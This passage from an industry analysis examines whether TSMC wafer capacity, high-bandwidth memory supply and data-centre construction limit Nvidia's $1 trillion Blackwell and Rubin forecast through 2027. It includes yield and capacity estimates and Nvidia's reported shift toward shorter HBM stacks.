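The pessimistic reading assumes that $1 trillion was the expected result, but Huang had called it a minimum and had left some products out of it. The reading looks worse in hindsight, because in August Nvidia told investors to expect revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44%, according to Visible Alpha (2026).

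### What Huang thought was scarce

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), held right after Huang left the stage, the interviewer asked him whether power or chip manufacturing was the real limit in 2026. He replied that everything was close to its limit and that "you couldn't double anything, really".

The interviewer suggested that chips were now the bigger problem, since the United States had found more power than many people expected. Huang disagreed. He said that Nvidia had planned with a couple of hundred suppliers for very big years in 2026 and 2027, and that its supply chain could support everything he could see ahead. He most wished that "land, power, and shell would just get stood up faster".

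This can be consistent with the keynote. The supply chain could support everything "in sight" and Nvidia could still be short if "in sight" means the $1 trillion and "short" refers to demand beyond it. Suppose Nvidia plans to ship 100 racks, its suppliers could make parts for 120, and customers have sites ready for 110. Nvidia can carry out its plan, but neither its suppliers nor its customers could handle twice as many racks. If customers then ask for 150, Nvidia will be short because its suppliers can't make enough parts.

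If Huang meant that Nvidia lacked the parts for the $1 trillion itself, his remark would contradict what he told Stratechery within hours. This is another reason to think he was talking about demand above the forecast.

"You couldn't double anything" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it could be true even if every input could grow by 50%. The remark doesn't identify which input limited supply, although "close on everything" suggests that several had similar room to grow.

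Huang's wish for faster construction suggests that customers' sites worry him most. He took much the same position in November 2025, when Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS asked him to name the biggest bottleneck. Huang said all of the candidates were constraints, said he was "quite confident" about the supply chain, and described land, power, buildings and financing as difficult but solvable.

It suits Huang to say the problem is buildings, because Nvidia is responsible for securing chips, while its customers and their partners are responsible for most of the buildings. He also benefits from talk of shortages, because customers who fear missing out tend to order early. When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether Nvidia was the biggest winner from scarcity, Huang answered only that the company had planned well.

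His comment that nobody could find a GPU doesn't settle the question either, because late construction would also leave users short of GPUs. A cloud company can't rent out GPUs until it has a building to put them in.

### The forecast after March

Nvidia kept its forecast on the 20 May call, when Kress said that the company's work with suppliers gave it "full confidence" in $1 trillion from 2025 through calendar 2027. This was a stronger statement about delivery than Huang's in March because Kress linked the forecast to supply as well as demand.

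When asked what could add to the $1 trillion forecast, Huang put a larger share of leading AI developers' business first, followed by stand-alone Vera CPUs and then Groq-based products. Only the first could raise the figure as he had defined it, because that figure excluded the CPUs and Groq products.

In August, Kress said customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year" but cautioned that Nvidia's guidance reflected limits on supply, according to a report carried by Webull.

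## 2026: competition for TSMC's most advanced wafers

Much of the $1 trillion forecast depends on 2027, when Rubin should be Nvidia's main product. For Rubin, Nvidia switched to a newer kind of wafer that phone companies, CPU makers and rival designers of AI chips also wanted. TSMC told investors throughout 2026 that it couldn't make enough of these wafers.

### Process generations

Chips compute with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A process generation is a set of manufacturing methods that lets a foundry pack transistors at a certain density. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and usually cuts the power they use. The industry names generations in nanometers, such as "3 nm", but no part of the transistor has to be that size.

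Nvidia needed a newer process because its dies were already as large as TSMC can print. Rubin has 62% more transistors than Blackwell but the same number of compute dies. Some of the extra transistors may sit in the separate input/output dies, but most of the increase has to come from packing transistors more densely.

Blackwell's process, 4NP, is a refinement of TSMC's 5 nm process. The 3 nm family entered volume production in late 2022. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the 3 nm family is used for phones, AI and other high-performance chips, cars and connected devices. He also mentioned the base dies of HBM stacks, so some memory now competes with GPUs for the same wafers.

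TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process generation once it reaches a planned level, because its biggest customers soon move to the next one. In April 2026 Wei said TSMC would instead add three 3 nm plants because of demand from AI.

### Rival buyers

TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each process generation. The figures below for the first three quarters come from its call transcripts, and those for the last quarter come from 张.

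| Quarter | Total revenue | 2 nm share | 3 nm share | 5 nm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | not listed | 28% | 35% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | not listed | 25% | 36% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 8% | 33% | 28% |

If wafers make up a steady share of TSMC's revenue, its 3 nm sales rose by about 63% in three quarters, while its 5 nm sales rose 11%. Higher prices may explain some of the difference, but TSMC was probably shipping many more 3 nm wafers by the autumn than at the start of the year, and customers still wanted more.

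High-performance computing, TSMC's category for AI chips, CPUs and network chips, grew from 55% to 68% of revenue over the same period. Phones fell from 32% to 21%, but phone revenue in dollars dropped only about 9%. Wei said in January that expensive phones were selling well despite higher memory prices, and that TSMC still had to supply "a lot of wafers" for them. Phone companies should free some 3 nm capacity for Nvidia as they move their best models to 2 nm.

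Competition from CPUs for TSMC's most advanced wafers increased during 2026. AI agents need CPUs to run the ordinary software tools they use to carry out tasks. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia designed its own CPU because a slow one "holds back millions of dollars of chips". Nvidia also sells that CPU, Vera, separately, so Vera competes for supply with Nvidia's own GPUs as well as with other companies' CPUs.

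In April Wei said TSMC didn't "play favorites" when capacity was tight. In July he said it was working with customers to divide its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and XPUs, a loose term for other AI processors, such as those cloud companies design for themselves. Nvidia is a very large customer, but it can't count on getting every wafer it asks for.

### Why capacity grows slowly

When asked about speed, Wei usually said there were "no shortcuts". A plant takes two to three years to build, and he estimated that it would take another one to two years to reach full output.

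For a new plant, TSMC has to put up a building with a clean room, then install hundreds of machines, including extreme ultraviolet printing tools, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Engineers then run test wafers until the yield is acceptable, and customers check that chips from the new plant perform like those from the old one before TSMC raises output.

In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), for example, Wei said that construction of TSMC's second plant in Arizona was already complete. By October he expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. So TSMC needs at least 17 months to start volume production, even with a finished building and eager customers.

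Converting older lines is quicker. The 5 nm and 3 nm processes share many tools, and TSMC has been moving 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm work. It also shifts some jobs between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. But each converted line makes fewer 5 nm wafers. Conversion suits Nvidia fairly well as it moves from Blackwell to Rubin, but less well while it is still selling both.

### What TSMC told investors in 2026

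TSMC raised its sales forecast at every call after January, as the table shows. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported the October figures.

| Call | Expected 2026 sales growth | 2026 capital budget | Wei or TSMC on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | close to 30% | $52–56 billion | "very tight"; hard work ahead in 2026 and 2027 |
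| 16 April | above 30% | high end of $52–56 billion | likely to stay very tight |
| 16 July | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | "the gap is very big" |
| 15 October | about 44% | $60–64 billion | tighter in 2027 than in 2026 |

TSMC never gave a date when supply would catch up with demand. In July an analyst asked Wei whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei wouldn't guarantee an answer, but he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way. He declined to give a number when another analyst asked whether demand for 3 nm and newer wafers exceeded supply by much more than the 30% to 50% that the analyst said investors assumed.

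TSMC's supply outlook was worse in October. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 because demand kept rising. In July TSMC had foreseen no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of equipment as tight.

Customers exaggerate their demand in a shortage. Wei joked in July that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore discounts their requests before it decides how much to build. According to 박, TSMC's own estimate of demand still exceeded supply after it had considered customers' finances and access to power. That estimate is stronger evidence of a shortage than customer orders alone.

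TSMC's bigger budget won't produce a proportional increase in Rubin wafers. The midpoint of the budget range rose 15% between January and July, but Wei said this was partly because tools had become more expensive. TSMC also has to pay for later generations and for 2 nm capacity, which costs substantially more per wafer than 3 nm. In July, it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona without a firm schedule.

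TSMC's advanced capacity is still growing much faster than its total capacity. 박 reported that total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. An analyst on the July call recalled a TSMC chart that showed the 3 nm and 5 nm families together growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the figure "now is bigger".

### Silicon or power?

In January, an analyst asked whether a lack of electricity would hold back data centers. Wei said he had asked the big cloud companies the same question. They told him that they had started planning their power supplies five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". At TSMC's annual meeting in June, he said the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

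Huang gave nearly the opposite answer in March, when he wished for faster work on land, power and buildings. The cloud companies wanted more chips, so they had a reason to tell a supplier that chips were the problem. Wei was also describing rich companies that plan far ahead. Newer AI firms may have secured less power, so both men could be right about different customers.

By July TSMC was also checking the progress of buildings and racks to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. In October Wei said TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect data centers and power supplies in the United States, and that the results were good. These checks are better evidence than the January conversations, although TSMC had an interest in reassuring investors about its spending.

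### From wafers to Rubin GPUs

A wafer holds about 64 whole dies at the printing limit of 858 square millimeters, if the grid is well placed. Its usable area of about 67,900 square millimeters equals the area of 79 such dies, but some is lost at the edge because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. The estimates here use 60 dies per wafer, in case Nvidia's layout is less favorable.

Large dies also suffer more from defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

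**defect-free share = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)**

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 42% of dies this large would be perfect, rising to 65% with half as many defects. TSMC doesn't publish the real number for Rubin. Nvidia can also use some imperfect dies, because a GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit and Nvidia can switch off a faulty one. A reasonable guess is that 70% of dies are usable.

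Each GPU needs two compute dies, so:

**wafers needed = GPUs × 2 ÷ (60 × usable share of dies × packaging yield)**

The table applies the 95% packaging yield from the CoWoS estimate. The last column uses that estimate's starting figure of 12.4 million Rubin GPUs for 2027.

| Usable share of dies | 3 nm wafers per million GPUs | Wafers a month for 12.4 million GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70,000 | 73,000 |
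| 60% | 58,000 | 60,000 |
| 70% | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| 80% | 44,000 | 45,000 |

At a 70% yield, one wafer makes about 20 GPUs. Yield matters much more in chip fabrication than in packaging, since raising it from 60% to 70% would give Nvidia a sixth more GPUs from the same number of wafers.

TSMC doesn't disclose its 3 nm capacity, but Taiwanese press reports in November 2025 put the planned level at about 160,000 wafers a month. TSMC's revenue allows a rough check. If wafers make up 85% of its sales, 3 nm wafers brought in about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $20,000 to $25,000 each, that is about 175,000 to 220,000 wafers a month.

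Nvidia would therefore need roughly a quarter to a third of TSMC's 3 nm wafers just to make the compute dies for 12.4 million GPUs in a year.

### Other chips that need advanced wafers

The rack's Vera CPUs, NVLink switches, network chips and BlueField data processors need wafers too, as do the input/output dies in each GPU package. These chips don't all have to use 3 nm, and Nvidia hasn't published enough die sizes to calculate accurately how many wafers they need.

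If each Vera CPU used as much 3 nm silicon as one Rubin compute die, the 36 CPUs in a rack would raise the rack's need by a quarter. Nvidia would then need about 65,000 wafers a month, or 30% to 40% of TSMC's estimated total, not counting wafers for CPUs it sells separately.

TSMC's packaging expansion will increase competition for its wafers. Every 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month that Nvidia uses for Rubin require about 5,700 wafers of compute dies. If TSMC adds capacity for 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month during 2027 and Nvidia gets 55% of the increase, Nvidia will need another 22,000 3 nm wafers a month to fill its share. Wafers are therefore about as likely as packaging to limit Rubin in 2027.

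Wei said in July that power-management chips, which TSMC makes with decades-old processes, were also in short supply because AI data centers need so many.

### Why higher prices don't end the shortage

Nvidia could easily pay more for wafers. At 20 GPUs per wafer and the assumed prices, the compute silicon in a Rubin GPU costs Nvidia $1,000 to $1,250. Nvidia's October 2025 forecast implied about $50,000 of revenue per GPU package, so even if wafer prices doubled, it would want nearly as many GPUs. A phone company earns far less from each wafer, so the increase would affect it much more.

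TSMC has chosen not to ration its wafers by auction, a method that would favor Nvidia. In January it called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive sudden price increases of four or five times, although he admitted to envying a memory maker's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

Supply-chain sources thought TSMC's October earnings call showed it asserting its bargaining power more explicitly, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reported that TSMC's prices would vary with the technology and the place of production, which should help it recover the higher cost of plants abroad. A smaller wafer allocation is a much greater danger to Nvidia than higher prices.

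### What could add wafers before the end of 2027

A wafer takes five to nine months to become part of a shipped rack, so TSMC must start it by about the end of July 2027, and often by April, for Nvidia to count the sale that year. Most of the new plants therefore cannot supply wafers for 2027 sales.

| Source of 3 nm wafers | Volume production | Likely help for racks shipped by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
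| Converted 5 nm lines in Taiwan | under way | the most |
| New plant in Tainan | first half of 2027 | some, late in the year |
| Second Arizona plant | third quarter of 2027 | almost none |
| Additional Tainan plant | first half of 2028 | none |
| Second plant in Japan | 2028 | none |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan plant in October. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu saw the decision as a sign of confidence that AI demand would last for years. The plant will not help Nvidia meet its $1 trillion forecast. Converted lines and better yields matter more over the forecast period because they increase output at plants that are already running.

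Samsung already makes chips for Nvidia. Huang said in March that Samsung would produce the Groq chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia CEO sees US$1 trillion AI demand by 2027* (2026). Those chips can add to Nvidia's revenue without using TSMC's wafers, but Huang left them out of the $1 trillion forecast.

Moving Rubin itself to Samsung or Intel would take too long. Each foundry's process has its own design rules, so Nvidia would have to redesign the chip. Wei estimated that designing a product for a new process takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two. He has an incentive to make switching sound difficult, but even if it took half as long as he said, a project that began in December 2026 would reach volume production in mid-2028 at the earliest.

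TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans in Texas. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that Wei was still evaluating the idea and insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant. Terafab could add capacity for later chip generations, but it won't supply Rubin wafers in time for the forecast.

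### Risks in Taiwan

Until the second Arizona plant opens, TSMC will make its 3 nm wafers in Taiwan. Much of the expansion is in one city, Tainan, so a local accident could affect both new and existing lines.

Earthquakes are the most familiar danger. One near Tainan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) by its own estimate, or roughly 0.1% of its revenue for the year. A similar earthquake would spoil some wafers and delay some deliveries but barely change a three-year total. A much stronger one could damage tools that take many months to replace.

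A blockade or war would be far worse, and no other foundry could replace the lost Rubin wafers before 2028. Nvidia might keep shipping for a few months from dies and packages it had already received. A production halt lasting a quarter would then reduce its shipments by about a quarter's worth of Rubin racks. TSMC's results are little help in estimating the odds of a blockade or war, so it is better to treat either as a separate scenario than to take a few percent off the forecast.

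Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel is a more ordinary concern. Wei said in January that he worried about Taiwan's electricity supply before anyone else's. In April, during trouble in the Middle East, TSMC said that Taiwan had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May and that the company had its own reserves of helium and other gases. TSMC expected no near-term disruption, and its sales rose in each of the next two quarters.

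Tariffs would affect costs more than wafer supply. In January TSMC described them as a risk mainly for consumer products and other price-sensitive goods. A tariff on wafers alone would hardly affect Nvidia, because wafers make up a small part of a GPU's price. A tariff on finished racks would cost Nvidia's customers much more and could delay some orders, but it wouldn't stop TSMC from making the chips.

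## Summer 2026: the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

TSMC can supply the dies and packaging for a Rubin GPU, but the eight stacks of HBM in each package come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By August 2026, HBM was so scarce that Nvidia was testing future GPUs with much less memory, according to several reports.

### Why a GPU needs HBM

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the weights it uses from memory. The GPU can do the arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the weights, so memory speed often limits how quickly the model writes.

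A Rubin GPU can read its HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading all 288 GB takes 15 milliseconds. The ordinary memory attached to a Vera CPU delivers up to 1.2 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's launch specifications, so reading the same amount from it would take 240 milliseconds.

The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. A GPU processes many users' requests in each pass through the model's weights, and it has to store intermediate results for every conversation. If these results don't fit, the GPU must serve fewer users at once or fetch data from slower memory.

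### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. The manufacturer makes DRAM dies on wafers and adds through-silicon vias, like those in a CoWoS interposer, to carry signals and power between the stacked dies.

A new wafer is about 775 micrometers thick. A finished stack of 12 dies can be only about that tall, so the manufacturer grinds the wafer's back until a few tens of micrometers remain.

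The manufacturer tests the dies, discards the bad ones, and bonds the rest on top of a base die, which handles communication with the GPU. SK Hynix melts the solder between the layers and fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and press them together with heat. The manufacturer then tests the finished stack at high temperature and full speed.

One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If faults in different layers are independent and the manufacturer can't repair them, then:

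**stack yield = (share of layers that succeed)^(number of layers)**

| Layers that succeed | 8-high stack yield | 12-high stack yield | 16-high stack yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

At a yield of 98% per layer, 120 dies make ten 12-high stacks, of which about 7.8 work on average. The same dies make 15 eight-high stacks, of which about 12.8 work, giving about 8% more usable memory. Real stacks have spare vias and memory cells, so manufacturers can rescue some of the faulty ones.

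### HBM4 and Nvidia's tests

HBM4's 2,048 data lines per stack are twice as many as HBM3E has. The speed of a GPU's memory follows from a simple formula:

**memory speed per GPU = stacks × data lines per stack × bits per second on each line ÷ 8**

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. With eight stacks, each line must carry about 10.7 gigabits per second to reach Nvidia's original figure of 22 terabytes per second, and 9.4 to reach the later figure of 19.2.

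The base die also changed. SK Hynix used to make it with its own memory process, but for HBM4 it buys base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes them on its own 4 nm process.

A memory maker can't sell Nvidia a new stack in volume, however many it can make, until Nvidia has qualified it. Nvidia checks the supplier's samples for speed, heat, power use and error rate, first alone and then inside a GPU package. If a sample fails, the supplier has to change the design or the process and send new samples. Samsung announced a 12-high HBM3E stack in February 2024, but Korean newspapers did not report Nvidia's approval until September 2025.

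### Why more HBM means less memory for phones and PCs

Micron has told investors that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers, to produce the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. HBM needs more wafers because its vias and wide connections take up space on each die, and because stacking destroys some good dies.

If a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, a company that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM cuts its total bit output by almost 7%.

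This is one reason SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. On its October 2026 earnings call, managers said that more investment and plants would not automatically increase supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. The managers also expected shipments of PCs and phones to fall because memory was expensive and hard to get.

### The three suppliers in 2026

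By October 2025, SK Hynix had settled its HBM sales for 2026 and planned to start shipping HBM4 before the end of the year, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix*. HBM4 shipments reached full scale only in the third quarter of 2026, 杨 (2026) reported in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. The company expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter.

Customers were asking SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Manufacturing problems don't seem to be limiting the company's supply now. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised the target.

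SK Hynix also said it had "effectively sold out" of DRAM and HBM through 2029, but that includes sales still under negotiation. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years and require deposits or similar guarantees, so they are better evidence of demand than ordinary forecasts.

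The most important news for Nvidia from the call was that SK Hynix had already agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. Nvidia is almost certainly one of them, which would leave it little room to get more memory from SK Hynix for 2027, the last year of the $1 trillion forecast. It can still change how it uses the memory it gets.

Samsung said in February 2026 that it had begun commercial shipments of HBM4 that runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per line, well above what Rubin needs. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Samsung passed SK Hynix in total HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had agreed on the price and volume of all its 2026 HBM, and said in March that it was making HBM4 for Vera Rubin in high volume.

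None of the three publishes its share of Rubin orders. Early in 2026, the Korean press reported that SK Hynix would get about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4 business for the year. Bernstein's estimate covers sales to all customers and includes older kinds of HBM, so it doesn't contradict those reports.

### New memory plants

A memory wafer takes at least eight months to go from production start to a shipped rack, so it has to be started by about the end of April 2027 to count toward that year's sales. The SK Hynix dates below come from its October call, and the Micron and Samsung dates come from the companies' announcements in late 2025.

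| Plant | Timing | Likely help for racks shipped by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | full output by the end of 2026 | the most |
| Micron HBM packaging, Singapore | begins to contribute in 2027 | some |
| First SK Hynix plant in Yongin | begins production in 2027 | little |
| First new Micron plant in Idaho | first wafers in mid-2027 | none |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028 | none |

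SK Hynix is speeding up construction of the buildings at Yongin and at another new plant, M17, but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This protects the company from a glut but means a finished building may not add much memory at first.

TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*, published in early August, forecast that the industry would ship 50% to 60% more bits of HBM in 2027 than in 2026, and that this would still not be enough. To double its GPU shipments with the same share of HBM, Nvidia would have to cut the average memory per GPU by 20% to 25%.

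### Huang's optimism in July and the smaller designs in August

In July, Huang showed little concern about the memory shortage. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huang expected to deliver the systems on schedule. *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure* (Liang, 2026) summed up his message as accelerating growth, even with quarterly revenue near $100 billion. Neither remark means memory was plentiful, because Nvidia could ship a record number of racks and still have too little memory to meet demand.

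A few weeks later, TrendForce reported that Nvidia was reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. Until mid-2026 Nvidia had planned to use 12-high stacks of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. It was now also considering eight-high HBM4E, and HBM4 in either height. TrendForce said this was because a general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers available for HBM in 2027, and because 12-high HBM4E might not pass its tests or reach a good yield in time.

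The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had recently tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra. Some had 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, compared with the 1 TB Nvidia originally announced, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. On 7 August, Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, described the tests as a sign that the shortage was beginning to reshape Nvidia's most advanced products.

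The cut from 1 TB to 192 GB may be less drastic than it sounds, because the packages may not be the same size. The original Rubin Ultra had four compute dies and 16 memory stacks. Nvidia also tested versions with fewer stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The reported capacities match a package with eight stacks, like ordinary Rubin's.

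| Design | Stacks | Dies per stack | Memory per die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin with 12-high HBM4 | 8 | 12 | 3 GB | 288 GB |
| Eight-high HBM4 | 8 | 8 | 3 GB | 192 GB |
| Eight-high HBM4E | 8 | 8 | 4 GB | 256 GB |

If the test versions also had two compute dies instead of four, memory per die would fall from 256 GB in the original plan to 96 GB or 128 GB. That cut would be large, but proportionally much smaller than the cut in memory per package. Ordinary Rubin has 144 GB per die.

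Huang left Rubin Ultra out of the $1 trillion forecast, but its design affects the forecast because Rubin Ultra and ordinary Rubin GPUs use memory from the same makers. Every memory die that Nvidia saves on Rubin Ultra could go into an ordinary Rubin GPU.

### What Nvidia decided

Nvidia seems to have moved toward shorter memory stacks for both Vera Rubin and Rubin Ultra. In late August, Wang reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-high HBM4 for Vera Rubin (*Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, 2026). The reasons included heat and packaging yields as well as the shortage. In September, Wang reported a similar move for Rubin Ultra (*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026).

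In October, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two suppliers were aiming to start volume shipments of eight-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027. Wang also wrote that Nvidia was still reassessing its plans for Rubin Ultra, so the final design was probably not settled.

On its October call, SK Hynix gave the strongest support for these reports. Without naming Nvidia, it said some customers were choosing shorter stacks because HBM was scarce and they wanted to build more AI processors with what they could get. Its supply plans already allowed for a possible move from 12-high HBM4 to eight-high HBM4E.

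Nvidia has confirmed much less. Its specifications for Rubin now list the lower memory speed but still give 288 GB per GPU. On 3 November, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) described these as final. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that "our roadmap is intact", but it was responding to a report that a new rack for Rubin Ultra would be delayed to 2028, not to the reports about memory.

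The change may be larger in the NVL8, a smaller Rubin system with eight GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), a weaker source, reported that the NVL8 had lost 26% of its memory speed and 300 GB of its total capacity. That leaves about 8 gigabits per second on each line and roughly 250 GB per GPU. If the figures are right, the NVL8 could use HBM4 stacks that are too slow for the NVL72, so fewer stacks would be wasted.

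On 31 August Nvidia also announced its own version of HBM, called NVHBM (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia unveils alternative high bandwidth technology to bolster AI cards*). It has a custom base die and is supposed to offer 30% more bandwidth and use 15% less power than standard HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*. NVHBM still needs memory dies on top of the base die, so it won't do much to relieve the shortage.

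권 reported that Nvidia had also agreed to a $500 billion strategic partnership with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, which includes joint development of HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations. SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, but most of that increase will come too late to help Nvidia meet its forecast.

### How many GPUs a supply of HBM4 allows

The number of GPUs that memory allows is:

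**GPUs = usable memory dies ÷ (stacks per GPU × dies per stack)**

A Rubin GPU with 12-high stacks needs 96 memory dies, and one with eight-high stacks needs 64. Suppliers don't publish how many HBM4 dies Nvidia will receive in 2027, so the table uses an assumed supply of one billion usable dies after stacking losses.

| Rubin GPUs built | Average memory per GPU | GPUs, millions | NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
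| All with 12-high stacks | 288 GB | 10.4 | 145,000 |
| Half with each | 240 GB | 12.5 | 174,000 |
| All with eight-high stacks | 192 GB | 15.6 | 217,000 |

Switching completely to eight-high stacks would provide enough memory for 50% more GPUs, but Nvidia could build them all only if it also had 50% more compute dies, packaging capacity and other parts. The starting estimate was that packaging capacity would allow 12.4 million Rubin GPUs in 2027. With one billion memory dies, Nvidia would reach that number by using eight-high stacks in about half of its GPUs. Using them in more GPUs would leave some memory unused. This may be why Nvidia reportedly asked for a larger share of shorter stacks instead of replacing all the tall ones.

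Shorter stacks also need more base dies and more assembly work for the same amount of memory, as SK Hynix pointed out. A shortage of base dies or assembly capacity would reduce the gain.

The gain in 2027 will be smaller than in the table because of the late start and because GPUs must be packaged by November to be sold that year. If Nvidia used eight-high stacks in half of its Rubin GPUs from the beginning of April, it could make about 12% more GPUs from the same memory over the year. Volume shipments may start later in the quarter and will take time to build up, so the increase will probably be below 10%.

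Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks is good evidence that it expects memory to be at least as scarce as wafers and packaging. Using less memory per GPU helps Nvidia ship more GPUs only if it has enough of the other parts. Cost could be another motive, and Wang's September article emphasized it. But a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars should justify a few thousand dollars' worth of memory, so scarcity seems the more likely reason to use shorter stacks in ordinary Rubin.

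### When more GPUs don't help the customer

An eight-high stack has as many data lines as a 12-high one, so a GPU with shorter stacks can read its memory just as fast. A customer whose work depends mainly on arithmetic or memory speed loses little from the shorter stacks and can get more GPUs. TrendForce expected Nvidia to use fewer layers if it cut memory, since Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra was speed and its second was shipping more GPUs.

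A customer that needs room for a very large model gains much less. Suppose a model and its users' conversations take up 10 TB. They would need 35 GPUs with the full 288 GB of memory each, or 53 GPUs with the reduced 192 GB. An NVL72 rack could hold two copies with 288 GB per GPU, but only one with 192 GB.

In the billion-die example, total memory is 3 billion GB whichever stacks Nvidia uses. If all of Nvidia's customers were short of memory capacity, building 50% more GPUs would not let them run more copies of their models. They would have to buy more GPUs, networking equipment and electricity to do the same work. Most customers are probably only partly limited by memory capacity, and software can reduce the high-bandwidth memory they need by storing weights in fewer bits or moving older parts of conversations to slower memory.

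GPU counts will therefore become a less reliable measure of computing capacity in 2027. Nvidia could report strong unit growth while some customers get less use out of each GPU.

### Ordinary memory for Vera CPUs

The shortage goes beyond HBM. Vera CPUs use LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM also found in phones, on small removable modules called SOCAMMs. Nvidia's launch specifications allow up to 1.5 TB per CPU, or 54 TB per rack, more than 2.5 times the rack's HBM capacity.

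TrendForce reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the SOCAMM capacity on the Vera Rubin superchip because it expected LPDDR5X to remain scarce through 2027. Cloud companies and server makers had also been reducing the memory in ordinary servers since early 2026.

Halving the ordinary memory in each rack would save 27 TB. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the wafers saved could make about 9 TB of HBM, over 40% of what a rack needs. That makes ordinary memory worth saving, even though memory makers can't switch immediately because HBM also requires equipment for vias and stacking.

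Customers use CPU memory to hold data that the GPUs need less often, such as older parts of long conversations, and to run the software tools that AI agents call on. Because of the cut, customers may have to fetch data from much slower storage drives.

### Who pays the higher prices

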